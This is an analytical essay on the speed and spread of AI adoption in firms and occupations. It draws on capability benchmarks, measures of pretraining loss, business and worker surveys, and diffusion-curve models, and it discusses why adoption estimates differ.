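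Other features of the survey could make AI seem more useful than it is. Each prompt contained all the information the task required, and the model had to produce only one piece of text. An accounts clerk has to find the invoice, open the right program and ask a colleague about a missing order number. Mertens and colleagues say that they measured capability, not adoption, and that the cost of fitting AI into a firm's work could hold back adoption, especially in small firms.

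A score of 7 is also a poor proxy for a firm's adoption threshold. At an 80% success rate, the best models in the survey could handle only tasks of about five minutes or less, so a firm that needed 99% reliability to leave AI unsupervised would have found almost nothing for it to do. But about nine in ten answers scored at least 4, meaning they were useful with edits, so a firm that planned to have a person check the work could have used AI for many tasks.

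The same task can therefore have two thresholds, a low one for AI with a human editor and a high one for AI alone. Many firms had probably passed the low one by 2025. If so, the distribution of thresholds has two peaks, and current surveys of assisted use are little help in predicting when unsupervised use will surge or how sharply.

### Progress since the survey

The newest model in the survey came out in August 2025. If AI has improved faster since then, every interval measured in years shrinks in proportion, even if thresholds are as varied as before.

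The most dramatic evidence of faster progress comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

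If success on the survey's tasks had sped up by the same factor, the success rate on tasks of a given length would rise from 10% to 90% in a year and a half. But that conversion is doubtful, because loss can miss large gains in capability. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved enormously through later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and also warned that loss leaves out what reinforcement learning adds.

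So loss understated progress before 2026 and may overstate the change since. Broader measures have sped up much less:

- **Epoch's index.** The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI. The survey already covers much of this acceleration.
- **Several measures together.** Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.
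- **Anthropic's index.** METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports. METR thought AI itself had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

A 1.9-fold acceleration would cut the survey's 10.7 years to 5.6, which is faster but hardly a crashing wave.

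Loss shows a sharp break in 2026, but two capability indices don't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they turn longer outputs into better results, but they present this only as a hypothesis. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw explains the break itself more simply, saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. If that is right, the steep line reflects one large jump in capability, and progress should slow again after it.

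Nobody knows where firms' thresholds lie on the loss scale, which is a more basic difficulty. A fall of 0.156 in loss might take 5% of tasks past their thresholds, or 50%. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Without knowing where the thresholds lie, we can't calculate the ratio of spread to speed, even if we measure perfectly how fast loss is falling.

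### Models that assume a spread

Economists who model AI's effect on the whole economy need a distribution of thresholds, so they assume one. Korinek and Suh compare two distributions of task complexity. In the first, complexity has an upper limit, as it would if the brain's finite computing capacity limits what people can do, and machines can eventually do every task. The second has a long tail with no upper limit, so some tasks always remain for people. The tail can also represent work that society chooses to keep human, such as judging court cases.

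Their simulated timelines depend heavily on the distribution of tasks, which they assume rather than measure. With an upper limit on complexity, machines can do every task within 20 years in one scenario and within 5 in another, matching the range Hinton gave in 2023 for AI as capable as people. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, well before machines can do every task. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, going from 10% of today's human tasks automated to 90% would take 220 years.

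In the 2023 model behind his three-year forecast, Davidson expressed the spread as how much more computing power it takes to train AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Epoch AI adopted the idea in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment, automation and economic growth affect each other.

The default settings of *GATE* put full automation at a training run of 10^36.5 operations, nearly eleven powers of ten beyond the largest run at the start of 2025. The thresholds for automating different tasks are spread evenly over the last 55% of that distance, or about six powers of ten. Epoch AI cites yearly growth of about half a power of ten in training compute, plus the equivalent of another 0.4 from better algorithms. At those rates, AI would cross the middle 80% of the thresholds' range in 5.3 years, or in 3.8 to 7.7 years across the range widths that *GATE* allows. In the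 model itself, the speed varies because a richer economy invests more in AI.

These figures look more precise than they are. Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for the size of the gap, and the default is based partly on forecasts of how much work AI might automate within a decade. The figure for full automation comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and Epoch AI allows for anything from about 3,000 times less computing power to about 30,000 times more.

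In all these models, a task is simply more or less difficult for AI. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, give each AI tool a direction as well, meaning the mix of tasks it produces, such as mostly drafting with a little fact-checking. A worker has to spend time supervising the tool, and its capability is how much it produces per hour of supervision. The worker also has an ideal mix, which is the kind of extra help that would raise output most. A tool that supplies exactly this mix becomes worth using at a certain capability, the entry threshold. For a tool that points in a different direction, the condition works out as

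capability × cos(angle between the two mixes) > entry threshold.

The cosine of an angle falls very slowly near zero degrees, so a small gain in capability allows for a large mismatch. At 1% above the entry threshold, the worker adopts any tool within 8 degrees of the ideal mix, and at 10% above, any tool within 25 degrees. If a job has two kinds of task that matter equally, and tools point evenly in all directions, adoption would start very suddenly, with the worker using 18% of tools at 1% above the threshold and 55% at 10% above.

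The start is less sudden with more kinds of task, because a tool can have the wrong mix in many more ways. With three kinds, the same two figures are 4% and 36%. The result is also limited to one worker choosing among many tools. Workers with different skills and jobs have different entry thresholds, and a wide spread of those thresholds would smooth the total across workers again.

Koren and colleagues also find a range of capability in which the worker uses the tool for only part of the job. This is consistent with the executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week. A small improvement in AI could bring in many users at once and still have little effect on output, since each would use it only where it helped most.

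### Measurements that could settle it

The cheapest test would be to give the survey's tasks to models from late 2026. If success kept rising at the rate of 2023 to 2025, the best models of November 2026 should pass on about 81% of 90-minute tasks. If progress sped up 1.9-fold in October 2025, they should pass on about 86%. If it sped up sevenfold in February 2026, as progress on loss did, they should pass on about 97%. A survey of this size could detect these differences if the raters were as strict as before. Including human-written answers would help, since even good human work might not always pass.

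Having each model attempt each task 20 times would show whether AI is reliable on some tasks or unreliable on all of them. If the average success rate were 60% but most tasks had either 0 or 20 successes, thresholds would be widely spread. If most tasks had around 12 successes, the tasks themselves would be much alike, and any smoothing would have to come from differences in firms' standards.

Neither test involves a firm's actual threshold. To measure thresholds directly, researchers would have to ask a sample of firms what success rate each of their tasks requires, with and without a person checking, and then test every important new model against those requirements. They wouldn't need to measure spread and speed separately, because s/g is the standard deviation of the dates on which AI reaches each task's threshold. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve and AI meets the requirements for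 20% of tasks at the start. If that share rises to 35% after two years, the 10–90 time is about 11 years. If it rises to 60%, the 10–90 time is under 5 years.

Such a study would need tests that remain useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Tests of ordinary office work may remain useful for longer, because a firm can require a success rate as high as 99.9%, and a model that succeeds nine times out of ten is far from meeting that. The study could also record when each firm switched to AI, because a firm that switches three years after AI meets its requirements has been delayed by something other than its threshold.

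## Whether AI improves at different kinds of work at the same time

If a single underlying ability makes a model better at contracts, spreadsheets and scheduling, each new model brings many trades closer to their adoption thresholds at once. If these are separate abilities that AI companies have to develop one by one, different trades could reach their thresholds years apart. Most of the evidence comes from comparing AI models' scores on many tests.

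### One number for many test scores

Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden abilities that would roughly reproduce the whole table. In the simplest version there is only one:

score = loading × general ability + a part specific to that test.

Researchers first rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread across models. The square of a test's loading is then the share of the variation in its scores that general ability accounts for, so a loading of 0.87 means a share of about 75%.

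Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied a closely related method, principal component analysis, to the scores of 77 models on tests of common sense, knowledge, maths and programming in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. One component, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The results of much weaker models were also enough to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks as an agent.

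Later studies mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the largest component accounted for 79% of the variation on 12 tests, four of them designed to resemble paid work. The average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation on those four, and using three factors instead of the average raised this only to 81%.

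The share was only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used more varied tests, including watching videos, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. Epoch AI still combines 41 tests into a single index of capability. But the index isn't evidence that only one ability exists, because the method behind it, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places all models on one scale from the start, as the simplest approach.

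### How release dates inflate the common factor

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which can make unrelated skills look like one ability. Suppose models improve by one point a year on every skill, and each model's score on each skill varies independently around that trend with a standard deviation of half a point. The correlation between any two skills is then 0.75 among models released evenly over three years, but 0.08 among models released evenly over six months.

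The first figure is close to the median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI reports between tests, with 0.79 for tests in the same field and 0.68 for tests in different fields. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations.

Zhu tried to remove this effect by adjusting every test for release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. The factor's estimated share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 model versions, the estimate is too uncertain to be confident of a real fall. Zhu also cites a study by Ryan Kearns, who adjusted for model size instead and found that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Some common ability therefore seems to remain among models of similar age or size.

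Even if a single common factor explained all the variation in AI models' scores, AI could become usable for different tasks at different times. Suppose five successive models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% at drafting letters, and 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% at closing a company's accounts. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation. But many firms could use the fifth model to draft letters, while none would let it close their accounts.

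Factor analysis misses this because rescaling the tests removes the differences in their levels and in how fast scores rise. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has the same limitation. It gives models separate scores for fields such as maths and software engineering, but rescales each field to match the general index, so the scores can't show whether AI is improving faster in one field than another.

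### What the common factor leaves out

In Epoch AI's analysis, models that scored high on the second component were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". The component was barely distinguishable from noise, but it fitted Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

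Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it helps everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work to improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI took Claude's weakness at maths as slight evidence for the contingent world, since getting better at coding hadn't made Claude exceptional at maths.

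Claude's weakness in maths may be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 performed within a point of their general level in maths, a smaller gap than earlier Claude models had. Anthropic may have worked on maths directly, or the improvement may have come from a more general ability.

Recent models are still better at some kinds of work than others. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on one coding test, up from its predecessor's 37%, but 68% on another, down from 72%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a test covering 11 fields but judged it bad at software engineering.

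In the contingent world, which trades get useful AI first would depend partly on where AI companies expect to make money. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors that can earn a high return on the best models, and they left government, real estate and insurance out of their test. If AI companies made the same choice when they trained models, insurers might wait years longer for useful AI than chip designers. But Epoch AI thinks the companies have enough money to keep improving everything at once. If so, even separate abilities could advance together for as long as the investment lasts.

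A single scale works less well once people are on it too. Most people do almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and not much better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore fits four abilities instead of one and estimates when the best models reach various human levels on each. One of the four, based on older question-answering tests, has no results for current models. The forecasts for the others, as of September 2026, were:

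| Ability | Level already reached | Forecast for higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | None left |
| Working as an agent | About that of a skilled generalist | Committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Solving abstract puzzles | Above the average person | Expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |

These dates are rough because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test had a score. The researchers had to add assumptions about how people and successive models rank before the calculation produced one set of abilities, and four of its ten runs still placed the human groups differently. But a firm deciding whether to adopt AI usually compares it with a worker, not with last year's model, and a single scale fails for that comparison.

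In this analysis, every model since 2023 outscores all the human groups on tests of scientific knowledge, but the researchers think these tests mostly measure breadth of recall, not the ability to do science.

### Differences between occupations

AI's success also varies by field in tests of actual work. In the worker-rated survey, its success rate across job families ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, a gap equal to about two years of progress. If the other 20 job families were spread evenly between these two, and all improved at that rate, the middle 80% of families would reach any given success rate within about 1.6 years of one another. By this measure, differences between fields would do little to smooth adoption.

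Job families also differ in how much AI's success rate depends on task length. Mertens and colleagues found that in the families where length mattered, making a task ten times longer lowered a 60% success rate by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points. A family with a high average success rate could therefore still contain long tasks that AI handles badly.

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, *GDPval*, uses harder tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues collected 1,320 of them from experienced professionals in 44 mostly digital occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average and often involve spreadsheets, slides or drawings. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

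The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on 47.6% of the tasks. The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some occupations every model did badly. The format of the work mattered too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text. (Occupations that produce plain text also tend to do different kinds of work, so the format may not be the cause.)

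Scores have risen quickly since then. LLM Reference's *GDPval* lists an official OpenAI score of 84.9% from April 2026. Scores could still differ widely between occupations. For example, the average would be about 85% if 40 of the 44 occupations were at 90% and the other four were at 35%.

Results can also vary widely within a profession. The top model on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scores 75.5% on tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that would take a professional several hours. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) also covers law and finance, but uses tasks so hard that the best model scored 12% across all 11 fields. AI could therefore reach a law firm's adoption threshold for routine documents long before it reaches the threshold for difficult cases.

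The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects. In the four-ability analysis, it is one of the three tests that most clearly measure how well a model works as an agent; a hard programming test is another. A model's score on the index is therefore a better guide to how well it can carry out other long tasks than to how much science it knows. This is some evidence that different kinds of long projects depend on a shared ability, and that this ability can lag behind knowledge.

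None of this evidence shows whether robots are improving as quickly. GDPval excludes manual work, and the survey's figure for installation and repair covers only tasks with a substantial amount of text, such as writing up a fault, which a model can do well without being able to replace a pump. A common factor found in tests done on a computer can't show whether physical work depends on the same ability. AI could therefore reach plumbers' thresholds many years after accountants', even if it improved at all office work at the same time.

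### The same pace but different dates

AI can improve at two tasks at the same rate and still reach their adoption thresholds years apart, because it starts from different levels or because firms require different success rates. The table shows how many years AI would take to reach a given standard in two job families, starting from the survey's average for each. It assumes that AI improves in both at the survey's rate of 0.411 a year in log-odds.

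| Required success rate | Installation and repair, from 69% | Legal, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Already reached | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 5.2 | 7.2 |

If both trades require the same success rate, they switch to AI at most about two years apart, whatever that rate is. If repair firms accept 80% and law firms insist on 95%, law firms switch nearly six years after repair firms. If law firms accept 60% because lawyers check every draft anyway, they switch about five months before repair firms, even though AI is worse at legal work.

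The GDPval study includes figures that show where such a standard might come from. Suppose an expert asks AI to do a task, checks the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. AI's own working time is short enough to ignore, so she saves time on average if

AI's success rate > time to check ÷ time to do the task herself.

Checking took 109 minutes on average and doing the task took 404, so the threshold was about 27%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have made the experts about 15% slower. GPT-5, at 39%, would have saved them about 11% of their time.

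An occupation where checking takes a tenth of the time needs a success rate of only 10%, while one where it takes six tenths needs 60%. At the survey's rate of progress, AI would reach those two levels 6.3 years apart. But Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that OpenAI's models went from winning roughly 10% of GDPval comparisons to 35% in a year. At that speed, in log-odds, the gap would be about 1.7 years. (The calculation leaves out the cost of errors that slip through. Reviewers judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, and a hospital might refuse that risk however much time it saved.)

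Evidence on whether use follows these differences in ability is limited. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares GPT-5.6's improvement on the GDPval tasks relevant to different business departments with the growth in those departments' use of OpenAI's most advanced models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That would account for about 12% of the variation in growth, and with so few departments, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

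### Results that would favour each side

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that they are unlikely to have seen in training. If scores tracked general capability among models released at about the same time, that would be evidence for a single underlying ability. An AI company could run a more direct test by giving one copy of a model extra training in accountancy, then comparing it with an untouched copy on insurance claims, nursing notes and building plans. Large gains in all three would mean that progress in one trade brings others closer to their thresholds, but if the model improved only at accountancy, AI would have to be trained for each trade separately.

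Even if the extra training helped everywhere, adoption could still be spread out. Researchers could also test whether it would be by measuring AI against the success rates that firms require and sorting the results by occupation. If AI reached those rates in most occupations within a year or two, differences between kinds of work would smooth the economic impact very little. If the dates were spread over a decade, the smoothing view would be right about the timing, even if a single ability had driven all the progress.

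## How fast businesses and workers have taken up generative AI since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its biweekly business survey in September 2023, and a quarterly survey of American workers began covering generative AI in August 2024. Since then, nearly all the large surveys have shown a fairly steady rise in use. Their estimates of the level vary widely, with American figures for late 2025 ranging from 18% to 78%.

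### The Census Bureau's count of firms

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a sample of 1.2 million businesses, divided into six groups. A different group gets the questionnaire every two weeks, so each firm gets it every 12 weeks. Each firm gets it four or five times before a new sample starts the next year. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025.

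At first the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. But a furniture maker that used AI only to write adverts and check invoices could truthfully have answered no. The question might miss many such uses, since the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that among European Union firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales and only about 21% in production.

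In November 2025 the Bureau began asking instead about AI use in "any of its business functions", and the measured share rose to about 17%, though hardly any of the increase was new adoption. Allen's figures imply that the share rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services, where AI often helps produce the service itself, and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing.

The change broke the Bureau's continuous record, and a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed it for that reason, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 isn't a reliable way to join the two series, because the ratio between them varies widely by industry and may have changed over time.

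Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every result since the change. The share using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Single results can move by a point for no obvious reason, but an average of six consecutive results includes each of the six groups once.

| Six surveys ending | Average share of firms using AI | Rise (percentage points) |
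|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 |

Adoption therefore sped up during 2026, though even in the last 12 weeks the net increase was only about one firm in 40.

Firms' plans were a good guide to this rise. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The actual share rose from about 21% in June to 25% by the start of November. Many individual firms could still have been wrong, with their errors cancelling out in the total. Even so, a jump in the number of firms planning to use AI might give a few months' warning of a sudden rush to adopt it.

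Large firms use AI most. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine and 23.3% of those with one to four. Part of this gap is expected, because larger firms have more workers who could introduce AI. If every worker independently had a 1% chance of bringing AI into the firm, 3% of three-person firms would use it, compared with 92% of firms with 250 people. The actual gap is far smaller, so very small firms use AI more than their size would suggest.

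The Bureau changed the question again from 19 October 2026, because of an executive order. It now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this used to be called AI. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, close to the last result under the old wording. The examples in the question also changed, from technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition to mostly uses, such as marketing, pricing and customer service. The unfamiliar name might discourage some firms from saying yes while the new examples encourage others, so the two effects could offset each other and leave the total little changed.

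### Payments, workers and British firms

Ramp, which provides company payment cards and pays bills for businesses, counts a business as using AI in any month when it pays for an AI product. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at 50.4% in March 2026, compared with a US government estimate of 18.9%. Ramp's figure had reached 55.9% by September, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

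Ramp's figure could be too high, because its customers aren't a random sample of American businesses and some may pay for AI that their staff barely use. But payments leave out free tools and AI features built into other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out, and this omission makes the figure too low.

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". This doesn't fit Ramp's own index, which was at 56% in July, according to TechInformed, and had not risen by September. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* also found that new adoption was slowing in August, while adoption in the Census figures was speeding up.

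Ramp's customers may be further along the S-curve than the average firm. But with a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds and steady progress, adoption at 56% of all firms should still be close to its fastest unless the ceiling is well below 100%. The halt may be only a pause, since Ramp's index also stood still in November 2025, at 45%, and then gained five points in four months. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* suggested at the time that the rapid rise earlier in 2025 had coincided with a big improvement in models, and that the effect of this improvement had faded. This would happen if a jump in capability took one batch of firms past their thresholds and the next batch needed something better. Ramp also changed its method during 2026, so small movements over the year may not mean much.

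*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, tracks the share of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 who say in surveys that they use generative AI for their job. The share rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest available. It dipped to 31.0% in late 2024 and has since risen by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points every quarter. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* also counts personal use and people without jobs, and on that measure the share rose from 44.6% to 61.8% over the same period.

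British figures have risen faster. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes a government survey of 3,503 telephone interviews conducted between January and April 2026. The survey found that the share of businesses using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, and had reached 45% in real estate (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026). The British Chambers of Commerce found a similar acceleration at a higher level, from 23% in 2023 to 25% in 2024, 35% in 2025 and 54% in 2026 (IT Brief UK, *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged*, 2026).

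A longer official series shows more gradual growth. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) reports that the share of firms with at least ten employees using AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, or about eight percentage points a year. Adopters used only 1.6 AI tools on average.

British firms seem well ahead of American ones in using AI, at 32% against 18 to 20% in the same months. Yet Britain's Office for National Statistics cites estimates that 36% of British workers use AI, compared with 43% of American workers. The St. Louis Fed found the same reversal between the European Union and the United States, and attributed it mostly to the wording of the firm surveys. It had used European data to predict that a broader question would put American firms' adoption at about 34% in early 2025. When the American survey asked a broader question later that year, the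 figure was only 17%, so wording explains some of the reversal but leaves much of it unexplained. The European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may help firms recall uses that they would overlook when answering a general question.

### Why figures for the same months differ so much

The table compares American estimates from the end of 2025.

| What the estimate counts | Share |
|---|---|
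| Workers who used generative AI for their job every day in the past week | 12% |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census) | 18% |
| Workers whose firm used AI in the past two weeks (Census) | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week | 35% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job at all | 41% |
| Businesses on Ramp that paid for AI | 45% |
| Workers whose firm uses language models, according to executives | 54% |
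| Workers whose firm uses any kind of AI, according to executives | 78% |

Measured AI adoption can depend heavily on whether a survey counts firms or people. In an imaginary town, one employer has 1,000 staff, 100 of whom use AI, and ten shops have ten staff each, none of whom use it. Only 9% of the town's firms use AI, but 91% of its workers are at a firm that does, and 9% of workers use it themselves.

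In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ 27% of workers, while the largest 0.9% employ 56%, according to Allen's figures. Weighting firms by their number of workers raises the Census figure for AI adoption from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

Even weighted by employment, the Census figure is far below the 78% found in an Atlanta Fed survey of executives. About half of the remaining gap comes from the difference between counting only language models and also counting other kinds of AI, such as software that forecasts demand. Executives may know of uses that the person filling in the Census form doesn't, and about one in ten Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Senior managers may also feel pressure to say that it does. A survey of executives in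 four countries by Yotzov and colleagues found 69%.

Survey estimates of adoption also depend on who responds. A McKinsey survey that Benaich describes found regular AI use at nearly nine in ten organisations, but over a third of respondents worked at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, and few businesses are close to that size.

Surveys of workers differ mainly in how much use they require to count someone as a user. A Gallup poll described in Stockton's (2026) *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* found that half of employees used AI at work in early 2026, but only 28% used it frequently. Someone who asks a chatbot for one email a month counts the same in the 50% figure as a programmer who uses it all day. The 12% who use it every day are probably a better guide to AI's effect on output, though even they may use it for only a small part of their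 work.

### Fast companies inside a slow total

AI use has grown much faster in some organisations than in any of these series. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over the same six months, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to about 23%.

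Anthropic's estimate measures how much of its work AI leads, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The Census figure measures only the share of firms that use AI at all, so Anthropic could answer yes in both months and its surge wouldn't change the national figure. Anthropic is also not typical, because it builds the models and employs the people who know best how to use them. But its experience suggests that once AI passes an organisation's threshold for a kind of work, the change can happen within months.

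When local changes happen quickly but at different times, the total can still change slowly, as it did with hybrid corn. The table shows three imaginary economies in which every organisation's use of AI follows an S-curve up to the same ceiling.

| 10–90 time within each organisation | Spread of the halfway dates (standard deviation) | 10–90 time for the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years | About 10 years |
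| 5 years | 3.4 years | About 10 years |
| 10 years | None | 10 years |

These economies would look nearly the same in national figures, but working in them would be very different. In the first, a clerk's job could change completely within a year, even though the country had a decade to adjust. Her employer would have little time to retrain her, but she could look for work at firms that hadn't changed yet. In the third, everyone's job would change slowly and at the same time.

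The Census figures are consistent with sudden changes within individual firms. From November 2025 to October 2026, only about three more firms in every thousand were using AI at each survey than at the one before. Even if each new adopter reorganised its whole business within weeks, the total would still rise smoothly.

Some evidence suggests that industries are adopting AI at different times. Allen reports that AI use in finance grew by 127% in the year to September 2025 without slowing, while growth in most of the other large industries slowed from about the second quarter. Among workers, use grew fastest in manufacturing, rising 58% in the year to November, compared with about 30% in finance and professional services, where it was already much more common. But industry averages can obscure how quickly individual firms are changing.

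Spending data come closer to measuring how deeply each firm uses AI. The top 1% of Ramp's customers spent $7,449 per employee in a month and the top 10% spent $611, while the median firm spent $11.38, roughly the price of a subscription. This gap could exist because a few firms have already sharply increased their use and most haven't yet, or because AI is permanently more useful to software companies than to hotels. Changes in the top group's spending can't show which explanation is right, because different firms may belong to the group each month. The group's spending fell by 9.7% in August, but AI prices were also falling, so the drop doesn't show that those firms used AI less.

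Researchers would have to follow the same firms over time to learn whether the smooth total comes from staggered surges or from slow change inside each firm. Ramp has monthly payment data from more than 70,000 businesses and could measure how long each firm took to go from 10% to 90% of the level at which its AI spending eventually settled, adjusted for price changes. If most firms took about a year, at dates scattered over many years, staggered surges would explain the smooth total. Slow change inside each firm would be the better explanation if most took five or ten years.

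The Census Bureau already surveys each firm several times, so it could run a similar test if it asked what share of a firm's work involves AI. The British government's survey asks what share of staff use AI, which would help if the same firms answered every year. Halfway through the change in the first imaginary economy, about 45% of firms would be below a tenth of their final use, about 45% above nine tenths, and the other 10% in between. At the same point in the third economy, every firm would be at half its final use.

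Tracking individual firms over time would also show whether their surges in AI use happen at about the same time. If many began within a few months of the same model's release, their timing would be less scattered than the smooth past totals suggest, and the next surge could be large enough to show up in the national figures.

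## What diffusion curves fitted to AI adoption can and cannot show

Most of the Midwest had finished switching to hybrid corn by the time Griliches fitted his curves to its adoption. Today's data on AI adoption cover only part of the rise. Estimates of how long the rest will take are easy to calculate, but they are less precise than they look because they depend heavily on the ceiling, the level at which adoption stops rising, which such early data barely constrain.

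### Speed, midpoint and ceiling

A logistic curve has three unknowns: its speed b, the date of its midpoint and its ceiling K. Once an analyst has chosen the ceiling, the other two follow from a straight line, because

ln(P / (K − P)) = b × (t − midpoint),

where P is the share that has adopted by time t. The slope of the line is b, which gives the 10–90 time as before (4.4/b), and the line crosses zero at the midpoint. Instead of choosing the ceiling by eye, as Griliches did, an analyst can have a computer try many combinations of all three numbers and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared misses, a method called least squares.

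The Bass curve also has three unknowns, p, q and the ceiling. Langrené and colleagues describe the method that Bass himself used, which compares each year's new adopters with the total so far:

new adopters = pK + (q − p) × total − (q/K) × total².

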